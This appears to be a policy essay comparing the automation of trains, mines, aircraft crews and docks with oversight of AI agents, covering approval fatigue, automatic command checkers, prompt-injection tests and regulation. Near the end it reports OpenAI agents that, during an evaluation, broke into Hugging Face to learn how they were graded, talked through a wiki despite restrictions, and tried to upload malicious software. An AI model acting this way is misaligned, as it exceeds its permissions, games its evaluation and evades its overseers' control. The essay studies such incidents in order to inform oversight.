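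The agency later gave Aurora a three-month waiver to use beacons, starting on 10 April (FMCSA, 2026). That month Aurora applied for a five-year exemption that would also cover other companies (FMCSA, *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation*, 2026). In October the agency granted a five-year exemption for qualifying autonomous trucks (Garner-Bunch, *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*, 2026). An association of owner-drivers questioned whether the beacons are safe enough.

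The beacons have a reasonable safety case, because they come on at once and nobody has to walk along a highway. It is harder to tell why the regulator changed its mind. The companies had gained experience under the waivers, but a new administration that favoured driverless trucks had also taken office. Its September strategy included plans for federal driverless-truck rules and freight corridors across state lines, according to *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026).

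California has moved more slowly. Its governor vetoed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a person aboard heavy driverless trucks, but the state banned even testing them until 28 April 2026. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that the state issued its first test permits in August, to Aurora and Kodiak. A safety driver must stay behind the wheel during these tests. The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, had sued on 5 August to overturn the new rules, arguing that the state had not properly studied their economic effects or the risk to other road users.

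Driverless trucks are still a tiny part of American trucking. The company that installs Aurora's equipment aims to be equipping trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026).

### Dockworkers who barred full automation

A union with a veto can delay full automation, as American dockworkers have shown. The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas, went on strike for three days in October 2024, and its members ratified a new contract in February 2025. The contract raises wages by about 62 percent over six years and bars fully automated terminals and equipment until September 2030. Employers can still introduce machines that work with people, on terms agreed with the union.

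Like a mine, a container terminal is private and fenced, and most of the people at risk are workers. The technology also exists, as terminals in Rotterdam, Los Angeles and Long Beach use driverless vehicles or automated cranes. Dockworkers at the two Californian ports belong to a different union, which accepted employers' right to automate in its 2008 contract.

The eastern union has unusual leverage because one contract covers a whole coast, so shippers have few other ports to use during a strike. Its ban is an obstacle, but some employers might keep their workers even without it, because automated terminals are expensive and don't always move containers faster.

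### Four pairs with similar technology

Comparing cases with similar technology helps to narrow down the explanations.

Rio Tinto's AutoHaul trains show that the technology can handle level crossings, and the American crew rule is too recent to fully explain why freight trains there still have crews. Rio Tinto controls a remote railway that carries only its own ore, while American railroads run mixed traffic through towns. The American railroads' labour agreements also require two-person crews. We can't tell from this comparison which of these two differences matters more. An isolated American mine railway with a similar labour agreement would be a better test.

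The Paris and London metros both have strong unions and no competitor on their tracks, so neither factor explains why only Paris converted old lines to driverless operation. The main differences are London's narrower tunnels and the Paris region's willingness to pay. That leaves the cost of conversion, and who pays for it, as the explanation.

**New and old lines in one city.** Paris opened line 14 without drivers in 1998, while line 13 still has them. Both lines have the same operator, unions and national law, so this is the best controlled of the four comparisons. It also points to conversion cost as the obstacle on old lines. Labour resistance could explain some of the difference too, since a new line has no drivers to displace. But Paris redeployed line 1's drivers when it automated that line, which suggests that rebuilding was the larger problem.

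ALPA opposed removing either the flight engineer or the second pilot, so its opposition doesn't explain why only the engineer was removed. One difference is that removing the engineer still left two pilots. On the figures behind the 1 percent rule, a pilot has about a 1.14 in a million chance of becoming incapacitated in any hour. If illnesses are independent, the chance of both pilots becoming incapacitated in the same hour is about 1.3 in a trillion. Food poisoning could affect both, but removing the engineer still added very little risk of having nobody fit to fly. With only one pilot, that risk would be 1.14 in a million, about 880,000 times higher, so a machine would have to be able to take over.

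The evidence and the standard of proof also differ. By 1981, airlines had flown two-person jets for about fifteen years, but no airline has a comparable record with one pilot on large jets. American rules required the manufacturer to show that two people were sufficient, whereas EASA requires proof that eMCO is as safe as two pilots at the controls. Inadequate technology therefore remains a possible explanation, and the stricter test makes any inadequacy harder to overcome. McLucas and colleagues also assumed that flights longer than about eight hours would carry relief crews, which airlines hope eMCO would let them drop.

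### The cases side by side

In the table, "veto" means that a contract or law keeps the staff in place until a union agrees to a change. "Removed" includes services that never employed an operator.

| Case | New or converted | Site | Who bears the risk | Who must prove safety | Labour's veto | Financial return | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine trucks | Both | Closed | Workers | Mining company | No | High at large mines | Removed |
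| Rio Tinto's trains | Converted | Remote, with crossings | Workers, road users | Rio Tinto | No | Probably good | Removed |
| New metro lines | New | Closed | Passengers | Operator | No | Good | Removed |
| Paris lines 1 and 4 | Converted | Closed | Passengers | Operator | Partial | Fair, with public money | Removed |
| London Underground | Converted | Closed | Passengers | Operator | No | Poor | Kept |
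| New York conductors | Converted | Closed | Passengers | Irrelevant to the contract | Yes | Good | Kept |
| US freight conductors | Converted | Open | Crew, public | Railroad, since 2024 | Yes | Modest | Kept |
| Second airline pilot | Converted | Open | Passengers, people below | Manufacturer | No | Small under current fatigue rules | Kept |
| Flight engineers | Mostly new aircraft | Open | Passengers, people below | Manufacturer | At some airlines | Good | Removed |
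| Diesel firemen | Converted | Open | Crew, public | Disputed before arbitrators | Yes, until Congress acted | Good | Removed |
| Lift operators | Both | Closed | Passengers | Maker and owner | Rarely | Good | Removed |
| Robotaxis | New | Open | Passengers, road users | Varies by state | No | Unproven | Removed |
| Driverless road trucks | New | Open | Road users | Company seeking an exemption | No | Unproven | Removed on some routes |
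| East Coast ports | Converted | Closed | Workers | Irrelevant to the contract | Yes | Disputed | Kept |

Staff remain in all three cases where a union still has a full veto. In the two other cases where they remain, London and the second pilot, the financial return is poor or small. Robotaxis work on ordinary streets, so an open site doesn't reliably keep people aboard. The removal of firemen and flight engineers is weaker evidence of this, because other people stayed in control.

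Fourteen cases are too few to establish which of the six factors matters most. Even if each factor had only two possible values, there would be 64 combinations, and the table could cover at most 14 of them. Some patterns would also fit so few cases by chance.

New services also tend to combine better returns with no existing staff and no union contract, so it is hard to attribute the removal of operators to any one of these factors. Filling in the table takes judgement too. Paris needed agreements with its staff to convert line 1, and someone who counted that as a full veto would record line 1 as a case where the union had a veto and the drivers were still removed.

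## Do these cases predict how far AI agents will be left to act alone?

An AI agent can rewrite a company's software, email its customers or place a trade, and someone has to decide which of these actions need a person's approval. Trains and airliners are a fair guide to that decision in jobs that involve a licence, a staffing agreement or an expensive workplace. Much of the work agents do involves none of these, so mines and new metro lines may be better precedents for that work.

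### The case for slow change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI's largest effects to take decades. They argue that after a better model is invented, companies still have to build useful products from it, and people have to change how they work.

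Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central generating station, electric power barely showed up in productivity figures. The gains came once owners redesigned factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Old metro lines have a similar problem, since a driverless train is of little use until the operator rebuilds the platforms.

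Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They listed about 50 uses of software that predicts what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. More complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions in testing partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

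"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that people will stay in control of AI agents without approving every step. Step-by-step approval gives up most of the benefit of automation, so either the approver stops checking properly or a less careful competitor wins. Instead, people will audit and monitor agents, limit their access and set automatic stops, much as controllers do on an unattended metro. Market pressure should help, because badly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. The paper's example is self-driving cars, where Waymo outlasted Cruise and Uber, which took more risks.

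If people lost the ability to notice what agents are doing and stop them, that would be stronger evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor than the spread of unsupervised agents, which would not refute them by itself. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) adds that their framework holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI systems rapidly improving their own successors.

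### Jobs people want people to do

Some jobs may stay human even if AI can do them better. Voters may insist on human legislators, and defendants on human judges. Parents may want a person to look after their child, and readers of a memoir want to know that somebody lived it. The market for a few crafts, such as violin making, may be too small for anyone to design a robot to do them.

Some of these reasons will last longer than others. The violin maker is protected by cost, and that protection would disappear if general-purpose robots became cheap. The parent and the reader are paying partly for the human. The preference for human judges is closer to the norms about residual risk in transport, which can weaken with experience, since people now ride lifts and metros without operators every day. But it is much harder to tell whether a judge, human or otherwise, has decided a case well than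 whether a lift has arrived at the right floor.

The argument also applies to fewer jobs than it seems to. People who want a human judge may not care who does the legal research, just as passengers who wanted a pilot did not insist on a flight engineer.

### The case for fast change

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor studied the wrong adopters. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group argues that the most aggressive users will set the pace. While a hospital spends months deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool, its doctors can open a chatbot. The group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. This is weak evidence that doctors are delegating decisions to AI, because a doctor who asks a chatbot to look over a treatment plan is still in charge of the treatment.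 But it does suggest that a hospital's approval process has limited influence over what its staff use.

Agents also need little new infrastructure. A mine has to refit its vehicles and build a control room, while a coding agent runs on computers the company already has. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of coding agents more than doubled after late 2025. By comparison, the fleet of driverless mine trucks outside China grew by 6 percent in the year to July 2026.

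A software update can then change how much freedom the agents have, whereas converting line 4 of the Paris metro to full automation took about seven years. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Code would no longer ask users to approve each action by default (Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026)). Instead, an automatic checker reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. The change was due to reach new sessions on individual and team plans a week later. Users who had chosen another setting could keep it, and large corporate customers had to opt in at first.

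The comparison makes automation look a little easier in software than it is. Anthropic changed a permission in a week, but each customer still has to work out which jobs to give the agent and who will deal with its mistakes. A company that doesn't reorganise in this way may get an agent that works unsupervised on small tasks but changes little else.

In November 2025, members of both camps signed a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. If companies developed and deployed such systems within a decade, the normal-technology view would have failed. The camps therefore disagree mainly about how soon that could happen.

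Part of the signatories' shared view soon became outdated. They expected that AI before that point would be unable to work on its own for long periods. By August 2026, Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, was leaving research agents to work overnight and having people review the results in the morning.

### How much do agents do alone?

Most figures come from companies that sell agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The longest 0.1% of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. These numbers are already old, but how users changed with experience is still informative.

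New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. They had moved from approving actions in advance to stepping in when something looked wrong. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible, but an interruption is weak evidence of a safety check. In 17 percent of interruptions, the user stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

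Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by its customers' agents. About 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not see everything its customers had built. Human involvement was 67 percent on the most complex tasks and 87 percent on the simplest. We would expect the reverse if people focused on the tasks where an agent's actions were hardest to predict.

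Having a person approve every action is impractical. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one (both figures are illustrative). Checking them all would take more than eight hours. If 0.8 percent are irreversible, checking only those eight would take four minutes. But somebody, or more likely another program, first has to identify those eight, and the word "reversible" can be misleading. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't undo the disclosure of a customer's medical record to a stranger.

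### What happens when people approve every step

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents gradually make the people who supervise them worse at it. An agent's user is also its overseer, and has to follow its plans, tool use and results, which appear faster than anyone can read them. After enough requests for approval, users stop paying attention to what they are approving. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent will do what its plan describes. Overseers also lose practice at the work they are meant to check, as Bainbridge warned about industrial plants.

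Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses at important moments, and employers to rotate overseers and maintain their skills. Their work is a position paper, and much of its evidence about agents is early, but an experiment that Anthropic commissioned supports their main complaint.

The experimenters hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work with an agent. Once per session, they replaced an ordinary approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it, while the automatic checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

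The results imply that using the checker and the testers together would barely help. The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the checker let through, so the two together would have stopped 89.6 percent, compared with 89.0 percent for the checker alone. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the checker's, they would have caught about 16 of those commands, so the commands that the checker missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

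The experiment may understate what people can do. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and someone whose own database is at risk may look more carefully. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since agents that interrupt less get more work done. But the company's data from real use also supports the result. Users approve 97 percent of individual requests, though most of those requests are probably harmless.

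The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts. People seem much more willing to exercise judgement when a question is worth answering. Users may reject a plan only because they wanted something different, so the rejections don't prove that they oversee safety well. Still, people would probably have more control if they approved a few plans and irreversible actions instead of hundreds of single commands.

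Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that the checker works better than constant human approval but points out that it still misses 11 percent of dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. A tired human approver is poor protection against that too.

### Who has to approve an agent?

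A regulator must certify an aircraft before an airline can carry passengers in it. The United States has no general law requiring companies to certify AI agents before putting them to work. Whether an agent needs approval tends to depend on its job. Software that diagnoses patients may count as a medical device, and an agent in an aircraft would have to meet existing aviation standards, but an agent that reconciles invoices usually doesn't have to pass a comparable test.

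The European Union's AI Act goes further for uses it classes as high-risk, including hiring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 26, organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act as passed in 2024 set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in many cases to December 2027.

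Even once it applies, the duty may do less than a crew rule. Gan and Gan note that the Act does not specify how overseers should stay competent when AI does the routine work, unlike the American practice rules for pilots and nuclear operators. The Act's requirements also depend heavily on how an agent is used. The same agent would generally count as high-risk when ranking job applicants but not when writing code for an online shop.

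The Act places separate duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, whatever their customers use them for. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold reflects the model's size and training, and is a poor guide to how closely anyone will supervise a particular agent built on it.

Companies can also write safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) presents them as a tool that AI developers could adopt from nuclear power. They are much like the plans mining companies write before automating a site. A safety case provides less assurance if the developer that wrote it also decides whether to accept it. European railways have to show their argument to an independent assessor.

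### Labour agreements without a conductor

A few contracts restrict AI. The 2023 agreement between American film and television writers and the studios bars studios from treating AI output as a writer's work or requiring writers to use AI. It also sets a minimum number of writers for many series, which is about the closest thing in office work to a crew-size rule. The dockworkers' ban on full automation is stronger, but it concerns cranes and vehicles more than software.

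Most people who work with agents have no such contract. About 6 percent of American private-sector employees belong to a union. Software development accounts for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample, and very few people in that field are union members. A contract also binds only the employers who sign it, so a new company can start without its restrictions.

New York's conductors want to keep checking the doors because it is their job, but approving an agent's commands is no one's job, and the people who do it mostly find it a nuisance. Even workers who fight hard against agents that threaten their jobs may be glad to stop supervising them. By June 2026, 62 percent of Claude Code users had at some point switched off its permission checks or told it to stop asking about a type of command. They didn't need a union's agreement to do so, and often didn't need a manager's.

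### Liability could push either way

Courts have not let companies shift blame to the software they use. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misled about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The sum was only a few hundred dollars, but the same reasoning would apply to an agent that gave away much more.

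American negligence law asks whether a company took reasonable care, and following common practice is not always enough. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios. Few tugboats had them, but a radio cost much less than the cargo that was lost for lack of one, so the court found the owner at fault. They conclude that even voluntary AI standards may have legal effect, because a court can use them to decide what was reasonable.

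It is less clear that liability would keep a person involved. If a cheap automatic check stops 89 percent of dangerous commands and a bored employee stops 14 percent, a company that relied on the employee may look careless. An American court once blamed a pilot for leaving the autopilot off. Companies therefore have a reason to use whichever safeguard works best, and for many routine actions that may be software.

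The developer's share of the cost is also unsettled. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. The EU abandoned a proposed AI liability directive in early 2025, though its revised product liability rules will cover software. Kierans and colleagues point to nuclear power, where an operator with inadequate security remains liable even if an outsider causes the harm. But American law caps the industry's liability for a nuclear accident, so victims or taxpayers would bear part of the cost of a large enough disaster.

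In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions that insurers can use to avoid covering harm from generative AI. A company with such an exclusion in its policy can still use an agent, but has to bear any resulting loss itself. A large bank can probably afford that, but a small accountancy firm might keep a person in charge of payments because its insurer insists. This is one of the more likely ways for liability to slow the spread of agents that act alone.

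### Safe compared with what?

Aviation and railways have agreed tests for residual risk, but AI agents have none. A single acceptable level of risk would also be hard to choose, because the same agent might both correct spelling and move money.

What to measure is also in dispute. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that researchers including Kapoor and Narayanan want developers to measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. Suppose two agents each complete 90 percent of tasks correctly, but one always fails at the same kind of task and the other fails at random. Users of the first can learn to do that kind of task themselves and more easily leave the agent alone with the rest, while users of the second have to check everything.

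Without an agreed baseline, developers choose their own. Anthropic set out to test whether its automatic checker was at least as safe as an average user clicking through approval requests. This resembles the equivalent level of safety that transport regulators demand, but it is much easier to meet. The baseline for eMCO was two trained pilots, while Anthropic's was people who approved 86 percent of dangerous commands in its own experiment. If the checker is safer than they are, that is a good reason to stop relying on them, but it does not show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

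The tests were also small by the standards of transport. An outside firm made 720 prompt-injection attacks on each of three Claude models with the checker switched on, and none succeeded. If the 720 attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the true success rate below about one in 240. But the firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and if the repeats added little new information, the limit is closer to one in 24. Real attackers can also keep changing their methods until one works. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

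### A person who signs may not be in control

A rule that keeps a person involved can still leave them less able to help. Gan and Gan report that after hospitals introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies, the share of colonoscopies without AI that found a growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was observational, so a change in the patients could explain some of the fall. If lost skill explains most of it, a licensing rule could keep every doctor in their job while they became less able to check the AI's work.

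Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that test, a signature has no value if the signer couldn't have spotted the error. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, which could put them in Elish's moral crumple zone.

Approval before release also comes too late for some dangers. In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Other OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, or tried to upload malicious software to a public repository. A rule that applied only to finished products would not have stopped these agents, because OpenAI was still evaluating them internally.

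Kapoor and Narayanan admit that their original essay paid too little attention to risks during development and was too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They maintain that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. They find it reassuring that such behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm, but this early discovery was partly luck, since these agents were bad at covering their tracks. Regulating the site, as Western Australia does with mines, would suit risks during development better than certifying the product, because the rules could cover a developer's computers and networks before it had anything to sell.

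### Four predictions

The transport cases suggest that outcomes will vary by setting. The predictions below are for the end of 2028, and any of them could be wrong.

| Setting | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed professions | In the US and EU, a licensed person still has to sign off most serious diagnoses and court filings | A large state or country drops the requirement for serious cases, beyond a limited trial |
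| New firms built around AI | They leave more work unsupervised than older rivals in the same trade | Older rivals give agents as much freedom just as early |
| Internal company work | Most firms with agents drop step-by-step approval for reversible actions but keep it for large payments and permanent deletions | Most drop it for both, or bring it back for both |
| AI developers' own research | Agents run most experiments from start to finish with no one approving individual steps | Outside audits find people still approving steps in most experiments |

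Licensed professions are the most like airlines. The law names who may do the work, and mistakes harm patients or clients who didn't choose the machine. Employment may hold up too. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but has hired 55 percent more radiologists since the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them. Demand for scans may explain much of that growth. Legal protection may also matter less than it seems, because a licence controls who signs a prescription but not whom a patient asks for advice. If most patients went to a chatbot first, doctors would keep their legal role but lose much of their influence.

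New firms, like new metro lines, have no staff to redeploy and no old procedures to rebuild. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes a newsletter that gathers articles, emails them to subscribers and collects payment without a manager. But Fagan points out that no corporation has yet dispensed with managers' judgement, because circumstances change in ways nobody can write instructions for. The prediction is therefore only that new firms will leave more work unsupervised than established ones. A fair test has to compare firms in the same trade, since founders will pick work that is easy to automate. The prediction could also fail because founders want something other than full automation. *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) argues that full automation is only one direction AI could take, and that teams of people working with AI are a promising alternative.

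For internal work, the main limit on autonomy is the damage a mistake could do. In an August 2026 survey by the technology news site VentureBeat, 56 percent of respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents said they let agents make some changes to live systems without human review, or were preparing to within a year. The July figure was 75 percent (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). The fall may partly reflect who answered, but it is still a reason not to assume that trust in agents only grows. At Adobe, agents build and check pricing pages by themselves, and engineers review the finished changes. This arrangement seems likely to become common.

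AI developers will probably go furthest in letting agents act alone, for much the same reasons that mining companies did. They own the computers, employ the people who know the system best and keep the benefit of faster research. The AI Futures Project also notes that they face little regulation when they use their own models. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The automatic checker is now the default inside the company too. It once stopped an agent from deleting training jobs running on hundreds of processors.

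The comparison with mines breaks down when agents affect people outside the company running them. A runaway truck stays on the mining company's land, but OpenAI's agents reached other people's computers. More incidents like that could lead governments or developers to require human approval again, which would make the prediction wrong.

This prediction is also the hardest to check. Kierans and colleagues warn that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, with wide permissions and out of regulators' sight. Both camps in the debate over whether AI is a normal technology want developers to disclose safety incidents and control methods quickly. Unless developers also publish how often people step in, or let auditors count the interventions, outsiders may not learn how much freedom the agents had until something goes wrong.
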